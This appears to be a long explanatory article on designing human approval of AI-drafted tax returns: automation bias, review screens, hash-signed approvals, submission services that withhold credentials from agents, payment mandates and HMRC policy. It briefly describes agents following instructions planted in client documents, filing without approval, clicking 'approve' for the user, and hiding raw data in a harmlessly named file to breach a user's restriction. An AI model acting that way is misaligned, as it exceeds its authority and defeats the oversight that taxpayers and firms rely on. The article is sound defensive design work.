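Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and concluded that automation bias affects both novices and experts and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. Attention suffers most when people have several tasks to do at once, as accountants often do in the week before a deadline.

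More accurate software could make reviewers more likely to miss the errors that remain. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in images that resembled airport baggage scans. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Checking tax returns is a different task, but a reviewer who has seen 60 correct returns in a row may also be more likely to miss an error in the next one.

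### How often people approve an agent's requests

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention when people have to approve too many things. Programming agents provide some of the best data on it, because many of them ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. In March 2026, Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* that users of its programming agent approved 93% of permission requests, and it named approval fatigue as a reason to let software make some of these decisions.

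A high approval rate can come from attentive or inattentive reviewers. Suppose 5% of requests are harmful. A perfect reviewer would reject exactly those and approve 95%. A reviewer who rejected 7% of requests at random would approve 93% overall and would let through 93% of the harmful ones. Telling the two reviewers apart requires knowing which requests were harmful.

In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users turned on automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong.

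Programmers can do this with little risk because they can usually undo a bad change. A tax preparer who stepped in after submission would have to file an amendment. If her software asks for 15 approvals while it drafts a return, she may also have little attention left for the one request that matters, permission to submit.

### What happens when volume grows

Suppose an accounting firm prepares 1,000 returns with software, and 80 of the drafts (8%) contain an error. If reviewers catch 70% of those, they correct 56, and the firm files the other 24 with errors.

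The firm then triples its volume to 3,000 returns with the same staff. Each return gets a third of the review time, and the catch rate falls to 40%. The software's error rate is unchanged, so 240 drafts are wrong. Reviewers correct 96 of them, and the firm files the other 144 with errors.

| | Original volume | Triple volume |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Returns | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Wrong drafts (8%) | 80 | 240 |
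| Share caught | 70% | 40% |
| Corrected | 56 | 96 |
| Wrong returns submitted | 24 | 144 |
| Share of submitted returns that are wrong | 2.4% | 4.8% |

The number of wrong returns filed has risen sixfold, although volume has only tripled. The firm could easily miss this because its reviewers now correct 96 drafts instead of 56 and so appear to be doing more. To keep the number of wrong returns at 24, they would have to catch 90% of errors at the higher volume. If they still caught only 40%, the software's error rate would have to fall from 8% to about 1.3%.

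The 70% and 40% figures are invented, and no study in this section measures how often accountants catch errors in AI-drafted returns. A firm would have to measure its own catch rate, for example by planting known errors in the review queue.

A single catch rate can also hide large differences between types of error. Suppose that 60 of the original 80 errors are copying or arithmetic mistakes, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 20 are missing facts, of which they catch 10%. Reviewers then correct 54 of the first type and 2 of the second, which is again 56 of 80, or 70%. But 18 of the 24 errors left in the submitted filings are missing facts.

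Now suppose an update removes every copying and arithmetic mistake, leaving only 20 errors. Reviewers still catch 2 of them, so 18 wrong returns go out instead of 24. The catch rate falls from 70% to 10%, although clients are better off and reviewers are as careful as before.

### Can human oversight make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect. They accept bad advice from the algorithms and sometimes override good advice. In his view, requiring human oversight also makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt, and when the system fails, the blame can fall on the employee who was supposed to prevent the failure.

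This could happen at the accounting firm. Suppose its staff used to prepare returns by hand, with errors in 3%, or 30 in every 1,000. The partners would never let software with an 8% error rate file returns alone, but they accept it because a CPA approves each one. If she catches 70% of the errors, 24 wrong returns go out per 1,000, and the decision was sound. If she catches only 40%, 48 do, and clients were better off before. The partners adopted the software because of the approval step, but nobody had measured how many errors it caught.

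Imperfect review still helps once the software is in use. Removing the CPA in that example would raise the number of wrong returns from 48 to 80. But that doesn't answer Green's main complaint, which is about the decision to adopt the system in the first place.

A better reply is that Green studied a different situation. Many of the policies have an official oversee an algorithm's prediction about someone else, and the official may have no better information than the algorithm. A taxpayer often has more information about her own return than the software does, though a CPA who never speaks to her may not.

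In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price point out that a person may be included in an automated process for several reasons, such as to correct errors, to make somebody accountable or to slow the process down. They want policymakers to state which role they intend and give the person what she needs to perform it. On this view, a signature can be worth requiring even from someone who catches few errors, but a firm should not then count it as quality control.

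Green proposes that before a government agency uses an algorithm, it should justify using one at all, show evidence that its planned form of oversight works, and submit both to public review. Public review makes little sense for a private accounting firm, but the requirement for evidence still does. Before the partners triple their volume, they could give their reviewers a few dozen old returns with known errors and see how many errors the reviewers find in five minutes per return.

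## What should the approver see and be asked to do?

A review screen should put the evidence for each change next to the decision about it. Five minutes may be enough to compare an interest figure with a bank statement, but not if the reviewer spends four of them looking for the statement. The screen should also ask the approver for any fact that the software lacks.

In the running example, a screen that shows only the $299 refund hides a definite tax increase and a doubtful deduction. Since a refund is welcome, the taxpayer would have little reason to look further.

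### A review screen for the amended return

A better screen treats the two changes as separate items. The version below assumes that she originally reported no interest at all.

| | Savings interest | Student loan interest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old and new value | Taxable interest: $0 → $640 | Deduction: $0 → $2,000 |
| Source | Bank statement, open at the interest payments | Bank statement showing payments to the lender; no loan contract |
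| Rule | Interest counts as income in the year the bank pays it | Only someone with a legal duty to repay the loan can deduct the interest, up to $2,500 |
| Effect on tax | $140.80 more | $440 less |
| What the software could not verify | Whether she has accounts at other banks | Who signed the loan contract |
| Question for her | Did you earn interest anywhere else? | Who signed the loan contract as a borrower? |
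| Choices | Approve, edit, reject, ask for advice | The same, but "approve" stays locked until she answers |

She needs the old value as well as the new one to see what the software changed. The two changes also alter lines that the software calculates. Total income rises by $640, adjusted gross income and taxable income each fall by $1,360, and tax falls by $299.20. A list of every changed line in form order would show at least seven figures, but only two need a decision. The screen should group the calculated lines under the changes that cause them and let her open the complete return.

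Seeing the source document lets the approver catch a misread figure. HMRC expects users of AI tax software to be able to identify the source data and understand how the software processes it. A missing document matters just as much, so if the loan contract is missing, for example, the screen should show an empty space labelled "loan contract".

Stating the rule shows the approver why the contract matters. An accountant also needs the tax year and a link to the official text, because rules and limits change.

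Each item's effect on tax shows the approver how much depends on it. The net figure should also appear, below the items and beside what it would be if an item were wrong: "If you are not a borrower on this loan, you will owe $141 instead of receiving $299."

The loan question asks who signed the contract, which she can know, rather than whether she qualifies for the deduction. It should offer four answers: only she signed, she signed with someone else, only someone else signed, or she doesn't know. If only her father signed, the software removes the deduction and shows her the new total before she approves anything. If she doesn't know, the deduction stays out until she finds the contract.

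"Edit" lets the approver correct a misread amount without rejecting the whole item. The software must then recalculate and show her the result again. "Ask for advice" should send the item to a professional with the documents and her question attached. HMRC also wants software to recommend professional advice where a case needs it.

People may need encouragement to admit that they are unsure. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment with 843 participants in which access to AI advice cut the share of "I don't know" answers by about 30 percentage points. Giving participants a stake in being right did not detectably change this effect. The approver should therefore be able to choose "I don't know" as easily as any other answer, and choosing it should lead to a useful next step.

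### How much existing approval screens show

Programming agents already ask people for approval many times a day, and their designers have tried many kinds of approval screen. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 59 papers, 21 products and 26 security add-ons as of April 2026, and found that 15 of the 21 products pause to ask for approval while the agent is working.

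The survey compares these designs by what the user approves, how finely the product divides the work, what triggers a request, which responses the product offers, how it limits interruptions and how much it shows. Displays range from a bare question such as "Allow this action?" to the old and new versions of a file side by side, or a summary that opens into full detail. Wang and colleagues found that products show the most detail for the rarest kinds of request. Most requests concern a single command and show little more than its text.

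Many products let the user answer yes, no or "always allow", but only a few, such as the agent-building toolkit LangChain, let the user edit the action before approving it. For filings, editing is much more useful than "always allow", because this year's answer about a loan may be wrong next year.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much the information on the screen matters. Each of 80 volunteers saw one of four screens and judged 12 requests from an AI agent, half of which broke a restriction the user had set.

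In one case, the user told the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent filled a harmlessly named file with raw invoice rows and asked to send it to the auditor.

| What the screen showed | Bad requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
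| The user's restriction and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, linked to a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. Organising them reduced bad approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but this gain is uncertain because the plausible range ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. People also took twice as long with the fullest screen as with the shortest, and approved slightly fewer legitimate requests. With only 20 people per screen and half the requests bad, the exact percentages won't apply to an accounting firm.

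People approved 7 of 30 requests in which a violation depended on several earlier steps, whether they used the linked screen or the log. An approver may therefore need to see each step behind a tax figure that passes through three worksheets, because one sentence about the result could hide where an error began.

### Do explanations help?

A persuasive justification, which software can write for each change, can make a wrong change harder to catch. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) asked people to check the factual accuracy of AI-written sentences. It compared unaided reviewers with nine groups who saw different parts of an AI fact-checker's output, with about 72 people per group. The main results cover sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence.

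Unaided reviewers were right 69.3% of the time, and those who saw only search results and quoted evidence were right 73.3% of the time. The evidence improved accuracy when the fact-checker's verdict was correct and did not detectably reduce it when the verdict was wrong. Also showing reviewers the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the verdict was correct, but made reviewers significantly less accurate than unaided ones when it was wrong.

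In a later round, after the pool of reviewers had more practice, evidence no longer improved accuracy, and showing the full reasoning with a verdict and confidence score reduced accuracy. An experienced accountant may therefore gain less from a helpful screen than a novice does, but a misleading screen can still make her less accurate.

Other experiments also found that explanations can raise confidence without improving judgment. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants became more confident after reading the AI's explanation but no more accurate than they were after seeing its answer alone. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, in which longer explanations increased confidence but did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

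Explanations work better when they make checking easy. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) assumes that reviewers weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only if checking took less effort than doing the task unaided. A link that opens the bank statement at the right line meets that condition, but three paragraphs on why the loan payments qualify do not, because the taxpayer would still have to find the contract.

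### Confidence scores

A label such as "95% confident" doesn't show what the score applies to. There may be little doubt that the software read $2,000 correctly, but it may have no information about who signed the loan. A single score for the deduction wouldn't show the approver which of these is uncertain.

The score may also be wrong. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a language model on questions where it should have been uncertain. The model expressed certainty in 80% of cases when it rated its confidence with a number, compared with 14% when it used words.

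Evidence on how people use AI confidence scores is mixed. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), showing the AI's confidence improved people's performance, although some participants were unsure whether to trust the score. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) cites earlier work in which scores helped people decide how far to trust a model but were not enough to improve the decisions people made with it.

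People can learn to correct for a misleading confidence score. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants did so over repeated trials with regular feedback, even when higher confidence meant lower accuracy. But a taxpayer who amends one return gets almost no feedback, and an accountant may hear about a mistake only if the IRS writes to the client.

Confidence scores may be more useful for directing the approver's attention. Jain and colleagues accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was high and used human verdicts for the rest. This raised accuracy from 87.7% for the AI alone to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when the humans also saw evidence. A firm could use well-tested scores to decide which items an accountant should examine first. On the screen, a specific message such as "no loan contract found" is more useful than a percentage.

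### Answering before seeing the software's answer

A reviewer who sees a proposed figure first may just look for reasons to accept it. One way to prevent this is to ask for her own answer before showing the figure. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this approach and two others meant to make people think: making them wait 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion, and requiring a click to see it.

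The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified it correctly 75% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people who were immediately shown its suggestion and explanation followed the suggestion in 64% of cases and picked the correct ingredient in 8%. With the three more demanding designs, people followed the suggestion in 48% of cases and picked the correct ingredient in 27%, but people with no AI picked it in 49%.

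The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that answering first is best. They did not improve accuracy across all meals, and participants found them more complex. The benefits were greater for people who enjoy thinking hard, which is a problem for software that anyone with a tax return might use.

Later findings are similar but less consistent. *Who Goes First?* (2022), a study of clinical imaging, also found that people relied less on wrong AI advice when they answered before seeing it. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reviews research in which experts who answered first used AI advice less, even when it was more accurate than they were. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three interventions of this kind failed to reduce bias in psychiatric assessments of violence risk.

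In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested asking reviewers questions instead. Their 214 participants reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Some participants had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some got no questions.

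People who examined assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, significantly fewer than those who considered changed steps. But after correction for multiple comparisons, they did not differ significantly from people who were asked no questions, and in one of the paper's statistical models the assumption questions are associated with less accurate feedback. The abstract's claim that these questions "most effectively reduced overreliance" is therefore too strong. Participants rated the questions about changed steps as more helpful, so a firm shouldn't choose a review screen by user ratings alone.

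For the amended return, making the taxpayer calculate her interest before seeing the $640 would waste time, because she would only read the same statement. But the answer about the loan comes from her, so the software should ask the loan question before revealing that $440 depends on it, so that the money does not influence her answer. None of these experiments tested that order on a tax return, but asking first takes only a few seconds.

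### Honesty declarations before the form

For several years, asking people to sign a declaration before filling in a form, instead of afterwards, looked like a free way for governments to get more honest answers. Shu, Mazar and colleagues reported this effect in *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient* (2012), based on two laboratory experiments and a field experiment with an insurance company's customers.

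In 2020 the original team and two other researchers reported that they could not replicate the result. *Signing at the Beginning versus at the End Does Not Decrease Dishonesty* reports no effect in five related experiments with 4,559 participants or in a direct replication with 1,235. In 2021 outside researchers found strong signs that someone had fabricated the insurance data, and the journal retracted the 2012 paper.

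If the declaration came at the top, the taxpayer would also be vouching for a return she has not yet seen. It belongs at the end, after she has decided on each item and looked at the complete return. Even there, it mainly establishes her responsibility for the return. In the experiments with prefilled returns, asking people to confirm each amount helped only when the error would cost them money.

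### One item at a time or in batches

Approving items separately lets the taxpayer submit the interest without waiting for the loan contract, but splitting a proposal does not necessarily make people better at judging it.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested different ways of breaking AI advice into parts. The designs changed how often people agreed with the AI, but not how well they told correct advice from wrong advice. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who were asked to approve each of an agent's actions as it arose still accepted 96 of the 238 actions that went beyond what the agent should have done.

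Too many separate requests lead to approval fatigue. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 papers and systems, lists low user effort as one of four main concerns in the field. Some agents ask for fewer, larger decisions. Devin, a programming agent, has the user review its plan and later the finished code, instead of every command.

Filing software could group items by what the approver has to check. Suppose a return has 40 proposed changes. In 36 of them, the software has matched a figure exactly to a bank's or employer's form, and the other four depend on facts it does not have. The approver could review the 36 in one table, with links to the documents, and answer a separate question about each of the other four. She would make five decisions instead of 40, and could still remove any line from the table.

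The software should ask for one decision on all changes that depend on the same fact. For example, where a child slept for most of the year might affect both a parent's filing status and a tax credit. If the software asked about each change separately, the parent could approve one and reject the other, leaving a return that contradicts itself.

Approving items separately also makes it easier for the taxpayer to choose only the favourable ones, such as accepting the deduction but rejecting the interest income. She may have a good reason to reject the income, such as the bank mixing up two customers. The software should ask for that reason and show it to any preparer who has to sign the return. It should make income reported by the bank harder to drop than an optional deduction.

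### Taxpayers, accountants and company officers

A taxpayer needs plain questions about her own life, with the legal detail available if she wants it. Highlighting the doubtful line may not be enough. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on decisions about tutoring and found that highlighting had no notable effect on overreliance. Expertise helped, but far too little to rely on. When the AI's label was wrong, the tutors gave the wrong answer 66.0% of the time, compared with 75.5% for the public.

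An accountant can check the rule and the calculation faster than her client can, but she doesn't know who signed the loan, so her screen should show the client's own answer, its date and any contract the client uploaded. If the client has not answered, the screen should offer an "ask the client" button, because an accountant who can answer for the client may be tempted to guess when she has 80 returns to finish.

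A company officer is responsible for far more changes than she can read. For a change as large as the reclassified $3 million repair bill, her screen should show the effect on profit, which accountant approved the change and why. It should also list any large change that nobody has reviewed. It need not display the thousands of routine entries, as long as she can open them and knows which controls cover them.

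The screen must show each of these approvers what the software removed as well as what it added. In the water report, the deleted copper reading should appear as a separate change, next to the sensor record.

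## How can a system ensure that only the approved version is submitted?

A good review screen is of little use if the software can submit a return before the approver has finished with it, or submit a different one afterwards. To prevent this, the drafting software must be unable to submit anything, and each approval must apply to one exact version of the filing.

### An agent that cannot submit

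The easiest way to stop a software agent from filing a return is to write "do not submit without approval" in its instructions. This usually works, but a language model can lose track of an instruction during a long task, misjudge what counts as approval, or follow instructions it finds in a client's document. If the instruction worked for 99.99% of returns, a vendor that prepares two million would still submit about 200 without approval.

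Withholding the filing credentials from the agent is safer than relying on instructions not to submit. These credentials are the password, certificate or access token that the authority requires before it accepts a filing. A separate submission service holds them, and the agent can only hand drafts to that service. If the agent ignores its instructions and tries to send a filing itself, the authority's computers will refuse the connection.

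The submission service should be simple. It compares a few values and then either sends the return or blocks it, so an outside programmer could check all of its code in a reasonable time. It doesn't read bank statements or calculate tax, and it needs no language model, which nobody can check that way.

The separation fails if the agent can reach the credentials in another way. If the agent works in the accountant's tax program, the firm should give it a separate login without permission to file. The agent should also have no access to the approver's email or text messages, which often carry sign-in codes and password resets, or to the list of authorized approvers. Anyone who can edit that list could add themselves, so a second person should confirm any change.

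The firm needs another way to file if the service breaks down on the day of a deadline, such as having the approver submit the return by hand on the authority's website. Leaving a spare credential where the agent can find it would mean the agent could submit a version that nobody approved.

### Freezing, hashing and signing

The service ties an approval to one version with a cryptographic hash, a short code that a standard formula computes from a file. A widely used formula, SHA-256, produces a 64-character code from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same code, but changing $640 to $641 gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same code. The hash exposes any edit to the return, but it doesn't encrypt the return or prevent anyone from editing it.

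The full procedure has six steps.

1. The service freezes the filing package. It saves the complete return and its attachments as a numbered version that nobody can edit.
2. It computes the hash of that version.
3. It builds the review screen from the frozen data, not from the drafting agent's summary or working files.
4. The approver proves her identity, reviews the return and digitally signs a short approval record. The record contains the hash, the filer, the form, the tax period, an expiry time and a random number that the service issues only once.
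5. The service recomputes the hash from the data it is about to send and compares it with the hash she signed. It also verifies her signature and her authority to approve this filing, and it checks that the approval has not expired and that the one-time number is unused.
6. The service marks the number as used, sends the package once and stores the authority's reply.

If the approver rejects or edits anything, or someone changes the return later, the service discards any approval and starts again with a new version.

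A digital signature uses a pair of linked keys. The approver signs with a private key, ideally kept on her phone or a small hardware device. The matching public key lets anyone who has it verify the signature, but it can't be used to sign. A small firm could use a simpler design in which the approver enters a one-time code and the service records her decision. But an outsider would then have to trust whoever runs the service, because that person could alter the record.

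The approval record repeats the filer, form and period so that the service can check the approver's authority without interpreting the return. For example, an accountant may have authority over a client's 2025 income tax return but not over the client's payroll filings.

If several systems store the return, they may write the same facts differently and so produce different hashes. One system might list the interest before the deduction and write the interest as 640.00, while another might reverse the order and write 640. UCP's *AP2 Mandates* (2026), part of a technical standard for online checkouts, deals with this by converting data into one standard form before anyone signs it. The method, called the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, fixes the order of the fields, the spacing and the way numbers appear. UCP requires it for records of consent because these pass through several systems and someone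 may need to verify them months later, but not for ordinary requests, which the recipient verifies immediately over the same connection. A filing service can avoid much of the trouble by storing the frozen file and sending that exact copy.

The service still has to add a few details when it sends the return, such as the time and a tracking number. These belong in an outer envelope that the hash does not cover. This list should be short and fixed, because anything in the envelope can change without the approver's consent.

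Some filings need more than one approval. When an accounting firm files a US return, the firm and the taxpayer could both sign the same hash to prove that they approved the same version. For purchases, UCP has one party's signature cover the other's. If the firm's signature covered the taxpayer's in the same way, it would also prove that the taxpayer had signed first.

A hash shows that a filing has changed, but not by how much. To use the IRS tolerance for small changes after signature, a firm would have to compare the two versions figure by figure. The lock described here instead requires a new approval after any change.

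### The amended return, state by state

At any moment, a filing is in one of six states, and the service allows only the moves in this table.

| State | Permitted next state | What causes the move |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Draft | In review | The service freezes the package and computes its hash |
| In review | Approved | Every required approver signs |
| In review | Draft | An approver edits or rejects something |
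| Approved | Sending | All of the service's checks succeed |
| Approved | In review | The approval expires |
| Approved | Draft | Someone changes the return or its source documents, or an approver withdraws |
| Sending | Accepted or rejected | The authority replies |
| Sending | In review | The authority confirms that it received nothing |
| Rejected | Draft | Someone starts to repair the return |
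| Accepted | None | Any further change needs a new filing |

A draft can't go straight to sending, and the passage of time can only move a filing back to review.

Suppose the taxpayer in the running example has an accounting firm file her amended return. Version 1 contains both changes and shows a refund of $299.20. On the review screen she answers that only her father signed the loan contract. The software removes the deduction, and the return goes back to draft. The service then freezes version 2, in which she owes $140.80. She signs it on Monday at 3 p.m., and her approval expires on Thursday at 3 p.m. The accountant, who must also sign, is away until Wednesday.

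On Tuesday the bank sends a corrected form showing $700 of interest instead of $640, and the firm uploads it. The taxpayer's approval is now stale because it was based on the old form, so the service cancels it. The software drafts version 3, in which she owes 22% of $700, or $154. She and the accountant sign this version on Wednesday.

The expiry time alone would not have cancelled her approval after the bank's correction. Version 2 had not changed, so its hash still matched, and her approval was valid until Thursday. If the accountant had signed before anyone uploaded the new form, the service would have sent the wrong figure. An expiry time limits how long an outdated approval stays valid, but the service also has to cancel approvals when the evidence changes. Three days is a reasonable limit for US individual returns, since the IRS does not let a firm hold a completed return for longer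 than that.

Suppose a fault in the drafting software changes the interest to $70 after both people have signed version 3. Before sending the return, the service recomputes the hash. It doesn't match the one they signed, so the service blocks the submission. The service must run this check on the data it actually sends. If it checked a stored copy and then rebuilt the return from a database, it could still send the wrong figure.

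Even if nothing goes wrong with the data, the connection could drop just after the service sends the amended return. The service would then have no confirmation that the tax authority received it. The authority might end up with two amendments to sort out if the service sends the return again, or none if it doesn't.

No design removes this uncertainty completely, but the order of events in step 6 limits it. The service marks the one-time number as used before sending the return, so an automatic retry can't send a duplicate if the reply is lost. The worst outcome is then an approved return that never went out. The service can detect this by using the tracking number to ask the authority what it received. If the authority offers no such query, someone at the firm has to phone.

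Large firms often run several copies of a service at once to handle demand. The copies must share one list of used numbers and update it in a single step, or two of them could send the same return at the same moment.

### What you see is what you sign

Matching hashes prove that the service sent the data that the approver signed, but not that her screen displayed those data correctly. If the drafting agent wrote its own summary for her, it could mention only the interest when the return also contained the deduction, and she would sign the return's hash without having seen the deduction.

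Designers of digital signatures have a principle called "what you see is what you sign". Building the screen from the frozen package follows this principle because the figures on the screen and in the return then come from the same source. The display can still mislead the approver if its template omits a field, cuts off a long list or mislabels a number. The developer should therefore test that every field in the package appears in the full view. The approval record should also identify the template version, so that an investigator can later reconstruct what the approver saw.

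The drafting agent can still write the questions and explanations on the screen, but it should not be able to write the figures. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of rules for purchases by AI agents, makes a similar division. It requires a "Trusted Surface", a secure interface that no AI agent operates and that displays what the user is about to authorise.

According to AP2, the Trusted Surface is trusted to obtain the user's informed consent. Her signature can prove which version she approved, but not that her consent was informed. In the running example, the taxpayer might confuse the loan contract with a later letter from the lender and wrongly tell the software that she signed the contract. The service would freeze the return, she would sign the right hash, every check would succeed, and the tax authority would receive the false deduction she approved. The lock also wouldn't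 stop an accountant from signing 80 returns in an evening without reading them.

### Payments as a comparison

EU payment rules have applied the same idea, which they call dynamic linking, to online payments since September 2019. The bank must show the customer the amount and the payee, and the code that authenticates the payment must work only for that amount and payee. If a customer approves €80 to a bookshop and someone then changes the payee or raises the amount to €800, the code becomes invalid.

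The hash extends dynamic linking from a payment's amount and payee to a whole return. A customer who checks those two values has checked nearly everything in the payment, and a phone can display both in large type. But an amended return has dozens of fields, so the approver depends on the screen to show her which ones changed. If she checks only the refund and the bank account, she will miss the loan.

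AP2, which Google introduced in September 2025, goes beyond dynamic linking because the software also chooses what to buy. The protocol uses mandates, which are signed digital records of what the user has authorised. Its earlier documentation distinguishes two relevant kinds. An Intent Mandate lets the agent buy while the user is away, within conditions she set in advance. A Cart Mandate records her final approval of one cart and its exact items. The Cart Mandate closely corresponds to an approval gate, while an Intent Mandate is more like a standing approval for a defined class of corrections.

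The current version of AP2 uses a single Checkout Mandate for both situations, with an open stage and a closed stage. The open stage records the user's goals and limits before the cart is final, so that the agent can complete the purchase by itself. Using a single mandate is sensible for shopping, but anyone who later inspects a completed purchase has to find out whether the user approved the final cart or only the limits. A filing system should clearly distinguish these two kinds of approval in its records.

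In April 2026, Google announced a version of its Agentic Payments Protocol for purchases with no human present. An agent could use it to buy concert tickets the moment they go on sale (Nawrocki, 2026, *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*). Speed matters there because the tickets may sell out within minutes, but an amended return seldom has to be filed that fast.

AP2 also has other parties check the agent's authority. The merchant verifies that the user has approved the agent to buy these particular items, and the merchant's payment processor verifies that the payment authorisation covers this checkout. A tax authority usually makes no comparable check because it does not see the approval record, so the submission service has to do the checking itself. AP2 also allows one company to fill several roles. A tax software vendor would probably run the drafting agent,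 the review screen and the submission service together, and its customers would have to trust it to keep the three separate.

These payment standards are still being developed. On 28 April 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry group that sets standards for secure sign-in, announced that it would develop specifications for purchases by agents. It will start from AP2 and Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard released in March, according to Shopifreaks' *Google and Mastercard contribute agentic commerce standards to FIDO Alliance* (2026).

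FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes a working group on authentication and delegated authority for AI agents. Its subjects include user-initiated and agent-initiated actions. The difference matters for filings because an agent that controls the taxpayer's web browser could click "approve" on her behalf, and the submission service would receive what looks like a normal click from her computer. Until there is a reliable way to tell the two apart, the service can have her confirm on a separate device that the agent does not control.

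### HMRC's policy on sign-in details and automation

HMRC (2026), the UK tax authority, published a policy on 27 May that prohibits sharing HMRC sign-in details for any purpose. The policy also prohibits asking for another user's details. HMRC treats it as sharing if a software product asks customers to type their HMRC password into the product's own sign-in page. Tax agents must use their own accounts and may see a client's data only with authorisation. Two weeks earlier, ICAEW's *Agents reminded not to use clients’ login details* (2026) warned accountants that using a client's details may breach HMRC's standard for agents.

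HMRC wants software to connect through an application programming interface (API), which lets programs exchange data directly. When an API requires the user's permission, they sign in and consent on HMRC's own site. The software then receives a token that gives it access without revealing their password.

The policy also bans automation tools from navigating Government Gateway, HMRC's sign-in service, or entering data into it. HMRC uses the term for software that imitates a human user, for example by controlling a web browser or copying data from the screen. The ban also covers software that only reads data. Password managers on a user's own device are still allowed, and so are the APIs that HMRC designed for filing returns.

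An AI agent therefore breaches the ban when it signs in to HMRC's website and fills in a return there, even if the taxpayer has read and approved every figure. The ban does not cover an agent that works through the user interface of the accountant's own tax program, unless that program signs in to HMRC by imitating a user.

The policy did not change the law. HMRC (2026) described it as a clarification of its existing position, and HMRC (2026) had already said in March that it did not support screen scraping or automated browsing. But in May HMRC acknowledged that established tax advisers and software companies use a wide range of automated methods, some of which arose because its APIs did not provide data the firms needed. Firms that need such data have no approved way to automate the work. If HMRC detects unsafe access, it may block the account, which it admits could disrupt filing and leave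 taxpayers at risk of penalties.

HMRC promised more clarity on safe automation "later this year" but appears not to have published it yet. Meanwhile, it has been tightening sign-in for tax agents. The Accountant's *HMRC to introduce MFA for agent online services* reports that agents who now use only a username and password will also need a one-time security code from a phone or an authenticator app. Ross Martin's *Agent Update 146 August 2026* (2026) reports that the final window for agents to register was approaching. A stolen or shared password will no longer be enough to sign in, as long as the software can't also read the code.

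HMRC's token system lets users connect software without giving it their passwords, but it doesn't check whether they have approved a particular return. A token proves only that the user once allowed the software to connect. If it also permits submission, the software can file a return the user has never seen, and HMRC would receive it through an approved channel. HMRC handled more than 5.4 billion API requests in 2024 to 2025, and a request looks the same whether or not someone carefully reviewed the return first. The vendor should therefore give the token only to the submission service. If the authority issues separate permissions for reading data and submitting returns, the vendor can give the drafting agent permission to read data but not to submit returns.

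HMRC could eventually require such an arrangement. Its *Strategic approach to third party software* (2026) says that HMRC focuses on the components of software that interact with its systems and does not want to direct how companies build the rest. A submission service is one of those components, so HMRC could set standards for it without regulating how the drafting agent works.

### The audit record

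If the tax authority questions the amended return two years later, the firm should be able to show what the taxpayer approved and on what evidence. Besides the final return and signature, the record should include every frozen version with its hash, the source documents, the questions shown to the taxpayer and her answers, each approval, rejection and cancellation, the result of each check, and the authority's reply. In the running example, it would show that the software first proposed the deduction, that she said her father had signed the contract, and that the deduction then disappeared from the return.

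The approval record is only useful if nobody can change it without being detected. A common safeguard is to include the previous entry's hash in each log entry. If someone deletes a cancelled approval, the hash stored in the next entry no longer matches the entry before it. A person who controls the whole log could recompute all the hashes, so the firm should regularly give the latest one to an outsider, such as its auditor.

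Tax documents contain a lot of private information, and the firm shouldn't keep them forever. It can store the documents separately and put only their hashes in the log, so it can later delete a document without breaking the chain. A hash alone doesn't hide a short answer well. The loan question has only four possible answers, so anyone could hash all four and see which one matches. The firm can prevent this by adding a long random value to the answer before hashing it and storing that value with the documents.

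Tax authorities may soon ask for such records more often. The UK government's explanatory note on *Clause 1* (2026) of a draft finance bill describes changes to HMRC's power to inspect computer records. The power would cover anything through which relevant tax information may be found, including software logic, metadata, and audit and transaction logs. HMRC could also require reasonable help from the software's developer. It could still demand only information that its existing powers cover.

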